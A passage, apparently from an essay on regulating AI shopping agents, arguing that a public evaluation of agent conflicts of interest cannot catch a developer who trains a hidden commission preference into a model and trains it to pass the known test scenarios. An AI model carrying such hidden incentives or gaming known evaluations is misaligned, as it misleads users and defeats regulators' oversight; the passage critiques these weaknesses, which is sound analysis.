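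Even with more scenarios, the evaluation would be a poor test of a dishonest developer. In one of Greenwood's examples, the agent learns from the request itself that it earns a 3% commission on sales from Samsung or Best Buy. A dishonest developer would train the preference into the model and leave the commission out of the instructions. It could also train the model to behave well on these scenarios, since they are public. Greenwood lists incentives acquired in training among the things the evaluation can't detect.

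If a certifier relied on a test like this, the FTC would have to produce evidence against a company whose agent had passed it, even if the company took commissions from the hotels its agent recommended. A trustee who took such commissions couldn't defend the deal even by proving it was fair.
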